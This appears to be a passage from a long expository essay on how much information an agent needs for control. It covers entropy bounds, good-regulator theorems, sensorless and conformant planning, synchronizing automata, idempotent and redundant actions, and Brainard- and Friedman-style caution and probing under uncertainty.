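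The proof shows that the same-start version fails because the open-loop term must also cover the distribution the mechanic acts on after the diagnosis, which contains only one fault. When the fault is certain from the start, the right repair adds no entropy, so ΔH_open is zero here and the limit is 2 bits, which the mechanic reaches exactly.

Touchette and Lloyd give a related example from chaos theory, in which every available action stretches small differences between states. If each action widens the range of possible states by a factor of at least 2^λ, the best open-loop policy adds λ bits of entropy per step. An agent must therefore gather at least λ bits per step to keep its uncertainty from growing. The data-rate theorem gives the same minimum for linear systems.

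Maximising over every start makes the theorem general but also weaker. The weakness shows when an observer uses the theorem in reverse, to work out from an agent's results how much the agent must have seen. In the guessing game, a player who sees four digits removes 2.17 bits. After subtracting the open-loop bit, the observer can conclude only that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information, well below the true figure of 4. The observer can raise this lower bound by choosing a different start. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player guesses right every time and removes 4 bits, so the observer can conclude that the player used at least 3.

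In some tasks, the theorem doesn't let an observer conclude that the agent used any information about its surroundings. Suppose it rains half the time, and a person has to go out with an umbrella when it rains and without one when it doesn't. The outcome is whether the person is out and suitably equipped. Someone who gets this right 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather. However, staying at home every day also makes the outcome perfectly predictable, so ΔH_open is a full bit and the theorem doesn't imply that the person looked outside. ΔH_open includes every way of making the outcome predictable without observation, even one that defeats the purpose of acting.

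### Measuring cost instead of entropy

One response is to measure how well the agent does at its task. Bania (2019), in *Information based approach to stochastic control problems*, compares an agent's expected cost with that of the best open-loop policy from the same start. He proves that the reduction in expected cost is at most some non-decreasing function of the mutual information between the agent's actions and the states the system passes through, and that this function is zero when the information is zero. Because he defines the function as the largest reduction available at each level of information, this general result establishes little more than that an agent needs some information to beat the best open-loop policy. Under stronger assumptions, he shows that the reduction is at most proportional to the information.

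In his simplest example, an agent wants to cancel a random error with a variance of 1, and its sensor adds noise with the same variance. Without the sensor, the agent can do no better than leave the error alone, so the expected squared error is 1. With the sensor, the best policy is to subtract half of each reading, which uses half a bit of information and reduces the expected squared error to 0.5. Each bit of information can at best cut the expected squared error in this system to a quarter, which halves the typical error.

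Bania also questions how useful the entropy theorem is for longer tasks. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the theorem for a single action, and the obvious extension adds up the information gathered at each step. Bania calls this extension very weak. It ignores the connection between earlier measurements and the current action, so some policies may violate it.

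### Can a little information give an agent a lot of control?

John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, conjectured a simpler rule, that observing N more bits allows a system to perform at most N more bits of optimisation. He measured optimisation by how well an agent can make the outcome Y reflect a randomly chosen goal G. The number of bits is the mutual information I(G;Y) under the best available policy, which is how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. Engineers measure the capacity of a communication line in a similar way, with the agent here as the sender.

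The power button fits the conjecture. Suppose the agent is told at random whether the television should end up on or off. Without looking at the television, it can't influence the odds of either state, which counts as zero bits of optimisation. If it looks first, it can produce whichever state is requested, which counts as one bit.

Wentworth then found a counterexample, with suggestions from others. A system takes a 50-bit password and a million-bit message, and outputs the message if the password is correct and all zeros otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the password has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it, or about one in a thousand trillion, so it transmits about a billionth of a bit per attempt on average. An agent that has seen the password transmits the full million bits. Observing 50 bits has increased the agent's optimisation by almost a million bits, so the conjecture is false.

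A one-bit password is enough to refute that claim. If the system accepts a message only when the sender correctly calls a coin toss, an agent that can't see the coin gets through half the time and transmits about 500,000 bits per attempt on average, while an agent that can see it transmits twice as many. Observing one bit can also more than double what an agent achieves, as it did for the agent with the power button, which went from zero to one.

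This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because entropy and optimisation in Wentworth's sense measure different things. Suppose the agent wants to send one particular message. Without the password, the outcome is all zeros almost every time, so its entropy is close to zero. With the password, the outcome is always the message, so its entropy is exactly zero. The password therefore hardly changes the entropy, which is the theorem's measure. But it lets the agent choose which outcome occurs, and Wentworth's definition measures that ability.

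The password is powerful because someone has already built a system that responds to it. A four-digit PIN contains about 13 bits, and a thief who learns one can empty a bank account, but only because the bank has linked the card, the cash machine and the account, and because the thief has the card and knows how cash machines work. So the number of bits in an observation is a poor guide to its value, which also depends on what the agent already knows and what its surroundings allow it to do.

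### Predictable outcomes and good outcomes

An action can lower entropy without improving the outcome. A faulty thermostat that brings every room to exactly 5 °C removes as much uncertainty about the temperature as one that brings every room to exactly 20 °C. A software agent asked to tidy a folder could make its contents predictable by deleting all the files without first listing them.

Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that controlling a system takes more than limiting its entropy, but they consider the ability to limit it a prerequisite. This is true when the goal is to keep a system within a small set of states, such as keeping a room at 20 °C. It is less convincing when the goal requires unpredictability. A card dealer wants the order of the pack to have as much entropy as possible after shuffling, and a poker player who never varies how often they bluff with a given hand becomes easier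 to exploit.

Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones show the difference between reducing uncertainty without information and with it. Earplugs muffle whatever sound arrives without changing in response, so they have no mutual information with the sound, and their entire effect belongs to the open-loop term. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy that cancels much of it. This copy depends closely on the sound and can block noise that gets through the padding. The headphones can also let voices through while suppressing an engine, which makes what the wearer hears less predictable than silence but more useful.

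The headphones cancel sound because their designers allowed for how it changes between the microphone and the ear. Information about the sound would not be enough on its own. A tape recorder on the same table also ends up with high mutual information with the sound, but it doesn't make the room any quieter. Mutual information measures how closely the action tracks the sound, not whether the headphones contain anything that can predict the action's effects.

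### Does successful control require a model?

Researchers who study the foundations of agency call a version of this question the agent structure problem. If something reliably brings about a particular outcome, must it contain a model of its environment? Touchette and Lloyd's theorem supports a limited answer: if an agent removes more entropy than any open-loop policy could, its actions must carry information about the state. Carrying this information is probably necessary for keeping an up-to-date model of the environment, but it is far from sufficient. For example, a light sensor wired to the power button could turn off the television whenever the screen was lit. Its action would carry a full bit of information about the television, even though the device would contain only a wire and no model.

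A 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby appears to go further. Its title is "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which derives a predictive model from an agent's success at many goals, objects more basically to what Conant and Ashby call a model. It reads them as showing that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. They then call this policy a model. The objection seems right, since the light sensor has a deterministic policy too.

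Control engineers have a more precise result, the internal model principle. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), a controller that perfectly cancels every disturbance of a certain class must, under suitable conditions, contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates those disturbances. For example, a controller that perfectly cancels a steady hum needs an internal part that can oscillate at the same frequency. The principle doesn't apply to an agent that performs well but imperfectly.

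Virgo and colleagues prove a more general theorem by changing what counts as a model. They begin with a set of acceptable states, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 °C. An agent is a good regulator if, from at least one starting condition, it and its environment stay within that set indefinitely. If so, an outside observer can consistently interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update correctly as new sensor readings arrive. The interpretation is partly the observer's choice, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same agent.

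The theorem covers simple devices because it allows the model to be trivial. A handbrake that holds a parked car has a single internal state and receives no readings. An observer could attribute only one belief to it, that the car is in some situation where the brake holds, and nothing that happens to the car can change that belief. If someone parks on a slope too steep for the brake, the car rolls away without changing the handbrake's internal state.

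## When does a fixed sequence of actions work without observation?

A handbrake doesn't need sensor readings because it performs only one action. An agent that carries out many actions in a row without observing the results needs a better reason to expect success. Some tasks provide such a reason, but it always depends on a feature of the world that can change.

### A known start and predictable effects

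In blindfolded Rubik's cube competitions, the solver studies the scrambled cube, puts on a blindfold and makes the whole sequence of turns from memory. Seeing the cube along the way wouldn't improve the plan, because the solver already knows where every piece started and what every turn does.

The same holds for any task with a known start and deterministic effects, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026), which tests language models as planners, defines its tasks this way. A function T(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, the task starts in s_0, and a solution is a list of actions that leads from s_0 to the goal.

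Suppose an agent follows a feedback policy π, observing each state before choosing an action. Its first action is π(s_0), the next state is T(s_0, π(s_0)), its second action is π of that state, and so on. Anyone who knows s_0, T and π can calculate this whole sequence before the agent moves. An agent that performs the calculated actions without observing anything passes through the same states. Since this is true for every feedback policy, the best fixed plan is as good as the best feedback policy.

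A fixed sequence stops being reliable if the agent is wrong about the starting state or if anything interferes along the way. If someone gives one face of a Rubik's Cube a quarter turn during a blindfolded solve, exactly eight pieces will be out of place at the end, no matter how many turns were left. The error stays the same size, as it does when a stepper motor skips a step.

Agents often plan as if they knew the starting state when they don't. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes planners that assume values for unknown facts, make an ordinary plan from them, and replan when an observation contradicts an assumption. This saves a lot of computation, but it relies on an observation exposing a wrong assumption before that assumption causes harm.

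### Actions that merge possible states

An agent that doesn't know its starting state and can't observe needs actions that bring different states to the same one, as a television's off button does. A single power button that switches between on and off can't do this, and neither can turning a Rubik's cube. Two different scrambles stay different after the same turns, so no fixed sequence of turns can solve every scramble. A long enough sequence can pass through the solved arrangement from any scramble, but the solver would have to look to know when to stop.

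Courses on artificial intelligence often teach this with a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot is in one of the squares, and each square is either clean or dirty, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. The robot has no sensors. It can move Left, move Right or Suck, and moving Right from the right-hand square leaves it where it is. Slides from UMass Amherst (2011) give a plan that works from all eight states:

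| Action | What must now be true | Possible states |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Nothing | 8 |
| Right | The robot is in the right-hand square | 4 |
| Suck | That square is clean | 2 |
| Left | The robot is in the left-hand square, and the other is clean | 2 |
| Suck | Both squares are clean | 1 |

If the eight states were equally likely at the start, the plan removes three bits of entropy without any observation. A lecture transcribed on Amara, a subtitling site, points out that moving right and moving left undo each other physically but don't undo what the robot has learned. A robot that goes right and then left has narrowed the eight possible states to four.

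*Blind Search* (2004), a set of lecture slides from the National University of Singapore, adds the complication that Suck may dirty a clean carpet. No fixed plan can then guarantee two clean squares. A plan without Suck fails if either square starts dirty. In any other plan, the robot's last Suck may happen on a clean square, because that square may have started clean and stayed clean through any earlier Sucks. The last Suck may then dirty the square, and no later action will clean it.

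The plan can still work most of the time. Suppose each square starts dirty half the time and Suck dirties a clean square one time in ten. Right, Suck, Left, Suck then leaves both squares clean in 90% of cases. Running the plan a second time lowers this to 82%, because the second run mostly uses Suck on squares that are already clean. A robot with a dirt sensor would succeed every time by using Suck only on dirty squares. A blind robot that knew both squares were dirty at the start would also succeed every time, because it would never use Suck on a clean square.

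### Reset words

Mathematicians study the same problem using automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states. Each action, called a "letter", takes the machine from its current state to exactly one next state. A reset word is a sequence of letters that brings the machine to the same state regardless of where it started.

The best-known example comes from the Slovak computer scientist Jan Černý. Volkov (2008), in *Synchronizing Automata and the Černý Conjecture*, turns it into a factory problem. A square part with a bump on one side travels along a conveyor belt, and the bump may point down, left, up or right. A high obstacle turns every part 90° clockwise. A low obstacle catches only parts with the bump pointing down and turns them 90° clockwise too, so that the bump points left. The factory wants every part to arrive with its bump on the left, and the shortest series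 that ensures this has nine obstacles:

| Obstacles | Where the bump may point afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Down, left, up, right |
| Low | Left, up, right |
| High, high, high | Down, left, up |
| Low | Left, up |
| High, high, high | Down, left |
| Low | Left |

Only the low obstacle merges possibilities, and only when "down" and "left" both remain. The high obstacles bring the remaining possibilities into position. Merging as early as possible, after two high obstacles instead of three, lengthens the whole series to ten obstacles because it leaves "left" and "right", which are opposite each other and take longer to bring together. A planner that always takes the quickest next reduction in uncertainty can therefore miss the shortest plan.

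Checking whether a reset word exists is fairly easy. Černý proved that a machine has one exactly when every pair of its states has a sequence that merges them. If so, the agent can merge two of the possible states, then two of those that remain, and so on until one is left. Finding the shortest reset word is much harder. Volkov reports that even deciding whether one of a given length exists is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely.

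Černý also built machines with n states whose shortest reset word has (n − 1)² letters, which is nine for n = 4. He conjectured that no n-state machine with a reset word needs a longer one. *Synchronizing Automata* (Szykuła, 2026) lists the conjecture as open. For 100 states, the conjectured limit is 9,801 letters, while the best proven limits are close to n³/6, or about 167,000.

Most machines need far fewer actions. Szykuła reports that if a machine has n states and two actions, and each action leads from each state to a random state, then for large n it almost always has a reset word of length at most about √n log n. Blind resetting is often harder than this result suggests, because people don't design machines at random. Many useful controls are reversible, and reversible actions never merge states, as a reset must.

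A plan may also work from more starting states than its author realised. In 1956, W. Ross Ashby set a puzzle about a haunted house with two ghostly noises, which respond to organ music and incense. His three-step solution assumes that both noises are on at the start, but Volkov points out that the same steps silence the house whichever noises are on at first.

### Orienting parts without sensors

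Walls and gripper jaws can merge states too. Goldberg's *Orienting Polygonal Parts without Sensors* gives the example of a robot at an unknown position in an empty square room. If the robot drives north long enough to be sure of hitting a wall, and then west long enough to do the same, it ends up in the north-west corner. A chair in the way could ruin the plan, because the robot might stop against it and couldn't tell it from a wall.

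Erdmann and Mason (1988), in *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, used this effect to orient flat objects. They dropped an object into a tray at a random angle and tilted the tray, so that the object slid into walls, along them and into corners. For some objects, a sequence of tilts leaves only one possible orientation. Their planner used a simple model of sliding to find such sequences, and a robot arm carried them out. They report that "sometimes the programs work". They also observe that these plans contain decisions whose outcomes are determined by the mechanics instead of a sensor. Volkov's low obstacle works this way. It turns a part only if the bump points down, so the height of the obstacle replaces a sensor and an if-statement.

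Goldberg proved a much more general result for a gripper with two parallel jaws. When the jaws close on a loose part, they turn it in whichever direction lets them move closer together, until a flat side rests against a jaw. A rectangle 3 cm long and 2 cm wide settles with its long sides against the jaws if it starts within 56.3° of that position in either direction, and otherwise with its short sides against them.

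A squeeze at any angle therefore leaves two possible orientations, 90° apart. If the gripper then opens, turns by 45° and closes again, the rectangle starts the second squeeze 45° away from lying on its long sides, in one direction or the other. Both cases are within the 56.3° limit, so the rectangle always ends up on its long sides. The plan still works if something turns the rectangle by up to 11.3° between the squeezes. This margin depends on the shape, and is only 2.7° for a rectangle 10% longer than it is wide.

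Goldberg's algorithm finds the shortest sequence of squeezes that orients any part with a polygonal outline, and he proved that such a sequence always exists. Squeezing can't distinguish orientations that it affects in the same way, such as two that are 180° apart, but if the part has no rotational symmetry, the gripper can distinguish them by pushing the part before squeezing it. *Computing Fence Designs for Orienting Parts*, by Berretty, Goldberg and colleagues, proves a similar result for fixed fences along a conveyor belt.

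The proof for squeezing assumes that there is no friction between the part and the jaws, that movement is slow, and that both jaws touch the part at the same moment. Goldberg notes that the last condition is almost never met, and his push-and-squeeze plans don't require it. In laboratory trials with two robots, these plans almost always worked as predicted. Occasionally, a part failed to turn into place during the push, possibly because the push was too short or because he had miscalculated the part's centre of mass. The guarantee therefore applies to the part as modelled, and a real part with uneven density may behave differently.

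The actions may not even need to be planned. Mannam, Volkov and colleagues (2018), in *Sensorless Pose Determination using Randomized Action Sequences*, tilted a tray at random and found that, under some circumstances, a long enough sequence also brings an object towards a single final pose. The conveyor belt example suggests why. A long random series of obstacles will eventually contain the nine in the right order, and no later obstacle can separate states that have already merged. This relies on each obstacle having a predictable effect. If an obstacle sometimes fails to turn a part, one known orientation becomes two possible ones again.

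*Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey of robots that learn by handling things, cautions that manipulating objects without sensors requires a model of how actions narrow down the object's possible states, and that a good enough model may not exist for complex systems. It would be much easier to predict how a flat metal part moves in a tray than how a bag of groceries settles.

### Planning for every possible start

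The vacuum plan and the obstacle series are both conformant plans, which reach the goal from every possible starting state without observation. *Compiling Uncertainty Away in Conformant Planning Problems with Bounded Width* (2014) defines a conformant plan as a sequence of actions that would be a valid ordinary plan for each of those states. Doctors similarly prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic instead of waiting for a lab to identify the infection. The treatment works against each of the likely bacteria, but a resistant strain adds a possibility it doesn't cover.

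A planner can look for a conformant plan by searching over sets of states instead of single states. It begins with the set of all possible starting states. Each action turns the current set into a new one containing every state the action could lead to. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that produces a set in which every state meets the goal.

The number of sets makes this difficult. A world described by n yes-or-no facts has up to 2^n states, and therefore up to 2^(2^n) − 1 non-empty sets of states. The vacuum world has three facts, eight states and 255 sets. With ten facts, there are 1,024 states and about 10^308 sets. Recording even one set becomes impractical as the number of facts grows, because a list with one bit per state takes about 134 megabytes for 30 facts and 144 million gigabytes for 60.

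Haslum and Jonsson showed in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information* (1999) that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows exponentially with the length of the problem's description in the worst case. Ordinary planning from a known start is also hard, but needs far less memory.

Černý's pairwise test doesn't remove the difficulty, because it requires a list of all the states, which is exponentially long, and assumes that the agent can perform every action in every state. *Synchronization of strongly connected partial DFAs and prefix codes* (2021) studies machines in which some states don't allow every action. In such a machine, a sequence that merges two possible states may include an action that a third possible state doesn't allow, such as opening a drawer that might be locked.

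Many real problems are far easier than the worst case. On a row of 100 squares, the vacuum robot has more than 10^32 possible states, but it can move left 99 times and then work its way right, vacuuming each square. This 298-action plan needs no search because dirt in one square doesn't affect the others.

Another way to simplify the task is to plan only for the most likely starting states. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) does this for a robot that gets its probabilities from a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and text. The planner adds possible states in order of probability until they reach a chosen total, then searches for a plan that works for all of them. If four states had probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% and the required total was 90%, it would plan for the first three. If the probabilities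 are right, the plan should fail in at most one run in twenty. If the model is overconfident, the planner may leave out the true state.

### Setting a value instead of adding to it

Suppose a heating controller receives commands over an unreliable radio link and can't reply. Each message gets through 90% of the time, independently of the others, so the householder sends every command three times. If the command is "set the target to 20 °C", the target ends up right unless all three messages fail, which happens 0.1% of the time. If the command is "raise the target by 1 °C", the target ends up right only when exactly one message gets through, which happens 2.7% of the time. Usually all three arrive and the target goes up by 3 °C.

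Setting the target gives the same result whatever the earlier target was, and repeating the command changes nothing. Mathematicians call an operation f idempotent if repeating it changes nothing, so that f(f(x)) = f(x) for every x. The result of an idempotent operation can still depend on the starting state. Rounding a temperature to the nearest degree is idempotent, but it turns 18.2 into 18 and 20.9 into 21. So an agent can safely repeat an idempotent action when it doesn't know whether the first attempt worked, but it may still need to know the starting state to predict the result.

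Programmers can often replace an action that is unsafe to repeat with one that is safe. For example, instead of appending a line to a file, a program can write the whole file, including the new line. A payment has to add to a balance, so it can't be replaced this way, but the sender can attach a unique number to the request. The bank then ignores any request whose number it has already processed, as long as it keeps a record of those numbers. The same precaution protects against duplicates when an AI agent repeats a tool call after missing the confirmation.

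These actions stop being safe when something else changes the same value. If the householder sets the target to 20 °C and then to 18 °C, a delayed copy of the first command may arrive last and set it back to 20 °C. Setting a value also erases whatever was there before. If an agent replaces a shared settings file, it produces the file it intended but deletes any line a colleague added to the old one a minute earlier.

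### Leaving the check to a lower-level loop

Sometimes an agent can act without checking because another mechanism does the checking. For example, a servo motor contains an angle sensor and a small controller. When an agent sends it the command "90°", the servo turns until its sensor reads 90°, and pushes back if something moves it. The agent can therefore send a fixed series of angles without observing the results. With a plain stepper motor, which has no position sensor, the agent wouldn't detect a missed step unless it checked.

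The internet relies on a similar arrangement. Under TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and files, the sending computer numbers the data, the receiving computer acknowledges what arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. Without this resending, if the network lost 1% of packets at random, a file of 1,000 packets would arrive complete only about once in 23,000 attempts. TCP lets a program hand over the whole file and leave the individual packets to the protocol.

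The lower-level loop can be purely mechanical. Goldberg describes the vibratory bowl feeder, which uses no sensors. It shakes parts up a spiral track, where pins and gaps knock wrongly oriented parts back into the bowl for another try. If a part has a one-in-four chance of passing on each attempt, about 94% of parts will pass within ten attempts. However, specialists have to design each track by trial and error, and a part in a position they haven't tested may jam it.

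A lower-level loop checks only its own postcondition, which is what should be true if its action worked. A servo checks the angle of its shaft, not whether the gripper is holding anything. TCP confirms that data reached the other computer, but not that the program there saved it. An agent can safely rely on the loop's check only if passing it guarantees that the agent's own goal has been met.

The arrangement also fails when the loop can't correct the problem. A load may be too heavy for the servo, or someone may unplug the network cable. TCP eventually stops retrying and reports an error, but this doesn't help an agent that ignores errors. Many cheap servos send nothing back, so the agent goes on to the next angle while the motor strains against an obstacle.

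### Repeating an action in case it fails

A traveller who must catch an early flight might set three alarm clocks. If each clock works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The traveller gains this reliability without checking whether any of the clocks works.

If all three clocks run off the same socket and power cuts are the only cause of failure, they fail together one time in ten, and the second and third clocks add nothing. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that the power fails on 2% of nights and that each clock's other faults are independent, with its total failure rate still at 10%. Each clock then fails on 8.2% of the nights with power, and the chance that none of them rings is

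0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ = 0.0205.

The traveller oversleeps about 20 times as often as they would if the clocks failed independently, even though the power supply causes only a fifth of each clock's failures. Adding more mains-powered clocks can't bring the chance of oversleeping below 2%, so one battery-powered clock would help more than ten of them.

A robot can use the same method on a slippery floor. Slides from the University of Trieste describe a vacuum world in which moving Right sometimes fails, so the robot repeats the move until it observes that it has left its square. A robot without sensors can move Right three times instead. If each attempt fails 10% of the time, it reaches the right-hand square 99.9% of the time, and extra moves do no harm because the robot stays there. On a longer row of squares, the extra moves could carry it past its target.

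Redundancy also protects against only one kind of failure at a time. An engineer who needs to be sure of stopping the flow in a pipe can fit three valves in series, since closing any one stops it. If each valve independently fails to close one time in ten, the flow continues one time in a thousand. But all three must open to restart the flow, and if each also independently fails to open one time in ten, the pipe stays blocked 27% of the time.

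Attempts planned from the same wrong model also share a cause of failure. If a planner has the wrong centre of mass for a part, its gripper may push the part the wrong way every time, so three attempts may do no better than one.

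## Is it better to act or to hold back when an action's effect is uncertain?

A gripper that keeps pushing parts the wrong way would do better to leave them alone. Its planner can't detect that its model is wrong, but it may have a rough estimate of how unreliable its predictions are, which it can use to set how strongly it acts. Governments and central banks face this problem when they adjust taxes and interest rates without knowing exactly how the economy will respond. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, the economist William Brainard (1967) found that the best policy under this kind of uncertainty differs significantly from the best policy under certainty.

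### How far to turn an unfamiliar dial

A guest in a rented house finds the living room 10 °C too cold, turns an unmarked dial on the wall and goes out for the evening. Let g be the gap, u the amount of turn, and k the number of degrees by which each unit of turn warms the room. The guest doesn't know k, only its mean m and standard deviation s. The error that remains is g − k·u. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, so the expected squared error is

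(g − m·u)² + s²·u².

The first term is the error the guest makes on average by turning the dial too little or too much. The second is the risk from not knowing the dial's effect, and it grows with the square of the action's size.

If the guest does nothing, the loss is g². A guest who treats the average effect as certain turns the dial by g/m, which makes the first term zero and leaves a loss of s²g²/m². This beats doing nothing only if s is smaller than m. To find the best action, set the derivative with respect to u to zero:

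−2m(g − m·u) + 2s²·u = 0, so u = m·g/(m² + s²).

The loss is then g²·s²/(m² + s²), which is below g² unless m is zero.

Suppose each unit on the dial is equally likely to warm the room by 0.5 °C or 1.5 °C. The mean effect m is then 1 °C, and the standard deviation s is 0.5 °C. Now suppose the dial might control the air conditioning instead of the heating, so each unit is equally likely to warm the room by 2.5 °C or cool it by 0.5 °C. The mean is still 1 °C, but s rises to 1.5 °C.

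| Action | Expected squared error, s = 0.5 | Expected squared error, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Full action, u = 10 | 25 | 225 |
| Best action | 20 (u = 8) | 69 (u = 3.1) |

In the first house, caution improves the result only slightly. In the second, the full turn leaves the room 15 °C too hot or 15 °C too cold, so the guest would have done better leaving the dial alone, whichever way it works. A turn of 3.1 units helps on average, although half the time it makes the room colder. The guest doesn't need to find the best turn exactly, because any turn in the same direction beats doing nothing if it is less than twice as large as the best one.

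In *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* (1972), Okun writes Brainard's rule as the fraction of the gap to close, 1/(1 + V²), where V is s divided by m. When s is half of m, the fraction is four-fifths. Okun, who favoured active economic policy, concluded that the rule usually calls for only slightly less action. Central bankers have taken the rule as support for moderation. According to *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), Alan Blinder observed that policymakers who are uncertain about their models may work out the right response as if they were certain, "and then do less".

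The rule applies only to uncertainty about the action's effect. If the guest also doesn't know whether someone will open a window, the added variation in temperature raises the expected squared error by the same amount at every dial setting, so the best setting stays the same. Economists call this certainty equivalence. In this model, a poor forecast of the surroundings is no reason to hold back. Okun explains that a poor forecast makes an action less likely to hit its target, but it also makes inaction more likely to end in a very large miss.

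It isn't always clear what holding back means, because the cautious choice is the one whose effects the agent knows best, and that may involve acting. Okun gives the example of a government whose budget surplus has averaged 1% of national income but now stands at −1%. If economists estimated the effects of budgets from past levels of the surplus, the government faces the least uncertainty by returning to +1%. If they used past changes instead, it faces the least uncertainty by staying at −1%.

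### Friedman's condition

Milton Friedman had approached the problem by asking when a policy makes the economy steadier over many years. Let X be the economy's deviation from its target without the policy and Y the policy's effect, with standard deviations σ_X and σ_Y and correlation r. The variance with the policy in place is

σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2r·σ_X·σ_Y.

This is smaller than σ_X² only if σ_Y² + 2r·σ_X·σ_Y is negative, which means that

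r < −½ · σ_Y/σ_X.

This is the condition in Friedman's 1953 essay *The effects of a full-employment policy on economic stability*. A policy that usually pushes in the right direction can still fail to meet it. If the policy's effects are as large as the disturbances, the correlation between the two must be below −0.5 for the policy to reduce the variance. At a correlation of zero, the policy doubles the variance.

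A smaller policy meets the condition more easily but can achieve less. The best size is σ_Y = −r·σ_X, which leaves a variance of σ_X²·(1 − r²). At a correlation of −0.5, the best policy is half the size of the disturbance and removes only a quarter of the variance, which reduces the typical deviation by just 13%. To halve the typical deviation, a policy of the best size needs a correlation of −0.87.

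Timing alone can weaken the correlation between a policy's effects and the disturbance it is meant to offset. Okun quotes Friedman's list of three delays. People take time to notice that the economy needs a correction, more time to make it, and then have to wait for its effects. Suppose a disturbance rises and falls in a smooth yearly wave, and the policy's effects are a mirror image of it but arrive two months late. The correlation is then −0.5, and a policy of this size does not reduce the fluctuations at all. If the effects arrive three months late, the correlation is zero, and a policy of any size makes the fluctuations larger.

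Brainard's rule and Friedman's condition give the same results where both apply. If the guest returns to the same house on many evenings, the gaps average zero, and the dial's effect doesn't depend on the gap, then the correlation between the disturbance and the dial's effect is −m/√(m² + s²). This is −0.89 in the first house and −0.55 in the second. Under Friedman's formula, the best-sized action therefore removes 80% of the variance in the first house and 31% in the second. The remaining 20% and 69% match the losses of 20 and 69 in the table.

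### What is a check worth?

Now suppose that the guest can read the room's thermometer by phone an hour after turning the dial, and can turn it again remotely. If k stays the same, one reading reveals it. In the first house, a turn of one unit leaves a gap of either 9.5 °C, which another 19 units would close, or 8.5 °C, which about 5.7 more would close. The check therefore removes the whole loss of 20 that the best unchecked action would have left. In the second house it removes a loss of 69.

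The guest has to sit in a cold room while waiting for the test reading. Suppose the loss is the squared error in each hour. In the first house, a full turn without a check gives an average loss of 25 an hour for as long as the heating runs. The one-unit test gives a loss of 81 in the first hour and none afterwards, so its total loss is lower if the heating runs for four hours or more. In the second house, the loss is 83 for the test and 225 for the full turn, so the test is better within the first hour.

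A one-unit test is too small in this example. A guest who starts with 8 units in the first house, then checks the result and corrects, loses only 20 in the first hour and nothing later. A small first step needs further justification, such as a limit on what the agent can undo.

A check helps less if the effect varies afresh each time, as it does when a golfer putts. Seeing where the ball stopped shows how far it still has to go but not how the next stroke will turn out. With the same figures as before, two strokes planned in advance leave an expected squared error of 11 when s = 0.5 and 53 when s = 1.5. Even without a look in between, two strokes leave less error than one because independent errors partly cancel. Looking between the strokes lowers the error to 4 in the first case and 48 in the second. The second reduction is small because the golfer's next stroke is so erratic that knowing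 where the ball is helps little.

In this version, the golfer should close the same fraction of the remaining gap each time. With s = 1.5, the average gap shrinks from 10 to 6.9, then 4.8, then 3.3. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* shows more generally that gradual adjustment is the best response when Brainard's problem extends over time. Gradual action need not be cautious overall. *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, uses "caution" only for a smaller cumulative response. A golfer with enough strokes closes nearly the whole gap.

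### Acting in order to learn

Suppose the guest doesn't know which way the dial works, and one unit is equally likely to warm or cool the room by 1 °C. The mean effect is zero, so Brainard's formula gives u = 0. The guest leaves the dial alone, learns nothing, and has the same reason to leave it alone an hour later. Turning it by one unit would change the gap to 9 or 11 °C. This would raise the expected squared error for that hour from 100 to 101, but the guest would learn which way the dial works and could then remove the error entirely.

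In the early 1960s, the Soviet engineer A. A. Feldbaum developed the theory of such actions under the name dual control. *Bayesian perspective on stochastic neurocontrol* describes the two properties of his controllers as direction (steering the system towards a desired value) and probing (drawing out information that reduces the controller's uncertainty). Uncertainty about k makes a purely cautious agent act less, but it may lead an agent that also values information to act more.

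Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, measured what probing is worth in a system with one variable and two steps. At each step, the system keeps 70% of its previous value and receives a constant push of 3.5, plus some noise. The controller tries to hold the value near zero, but its action has an unknown effect with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Four of the five rules they tested, including two that other researchers had designed to take learning into account, did nothing at the first step and had an average loss of 24.10. Bar-Shalom and Tse's own approximate rule began with an action of 2.40 and reduced the loss to 18.70. They also ran 10,000 simulations for each of a range of first actions. The best first action they tried was 1.67, with a loss of 17.60.

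Probing made much less difference in Bar-Shalom and Tse's other six cases, where the mean effect was either 0.5 or −0.5. In five of them, a cautious rule that ignored the value of learning came within half a percent of the lowest penalty. The rule called for action anyway, and those actions happened to reveal the effect. In the sixth case, errors at the first step carried no penalty, and the best first action was 0.85, two and a half times what a controller would choose if it treated its estimate as exact. Bar-Shalom and Tse add that two steps leave little time to use what the controller has learned, so longer tasks might favour probing more.

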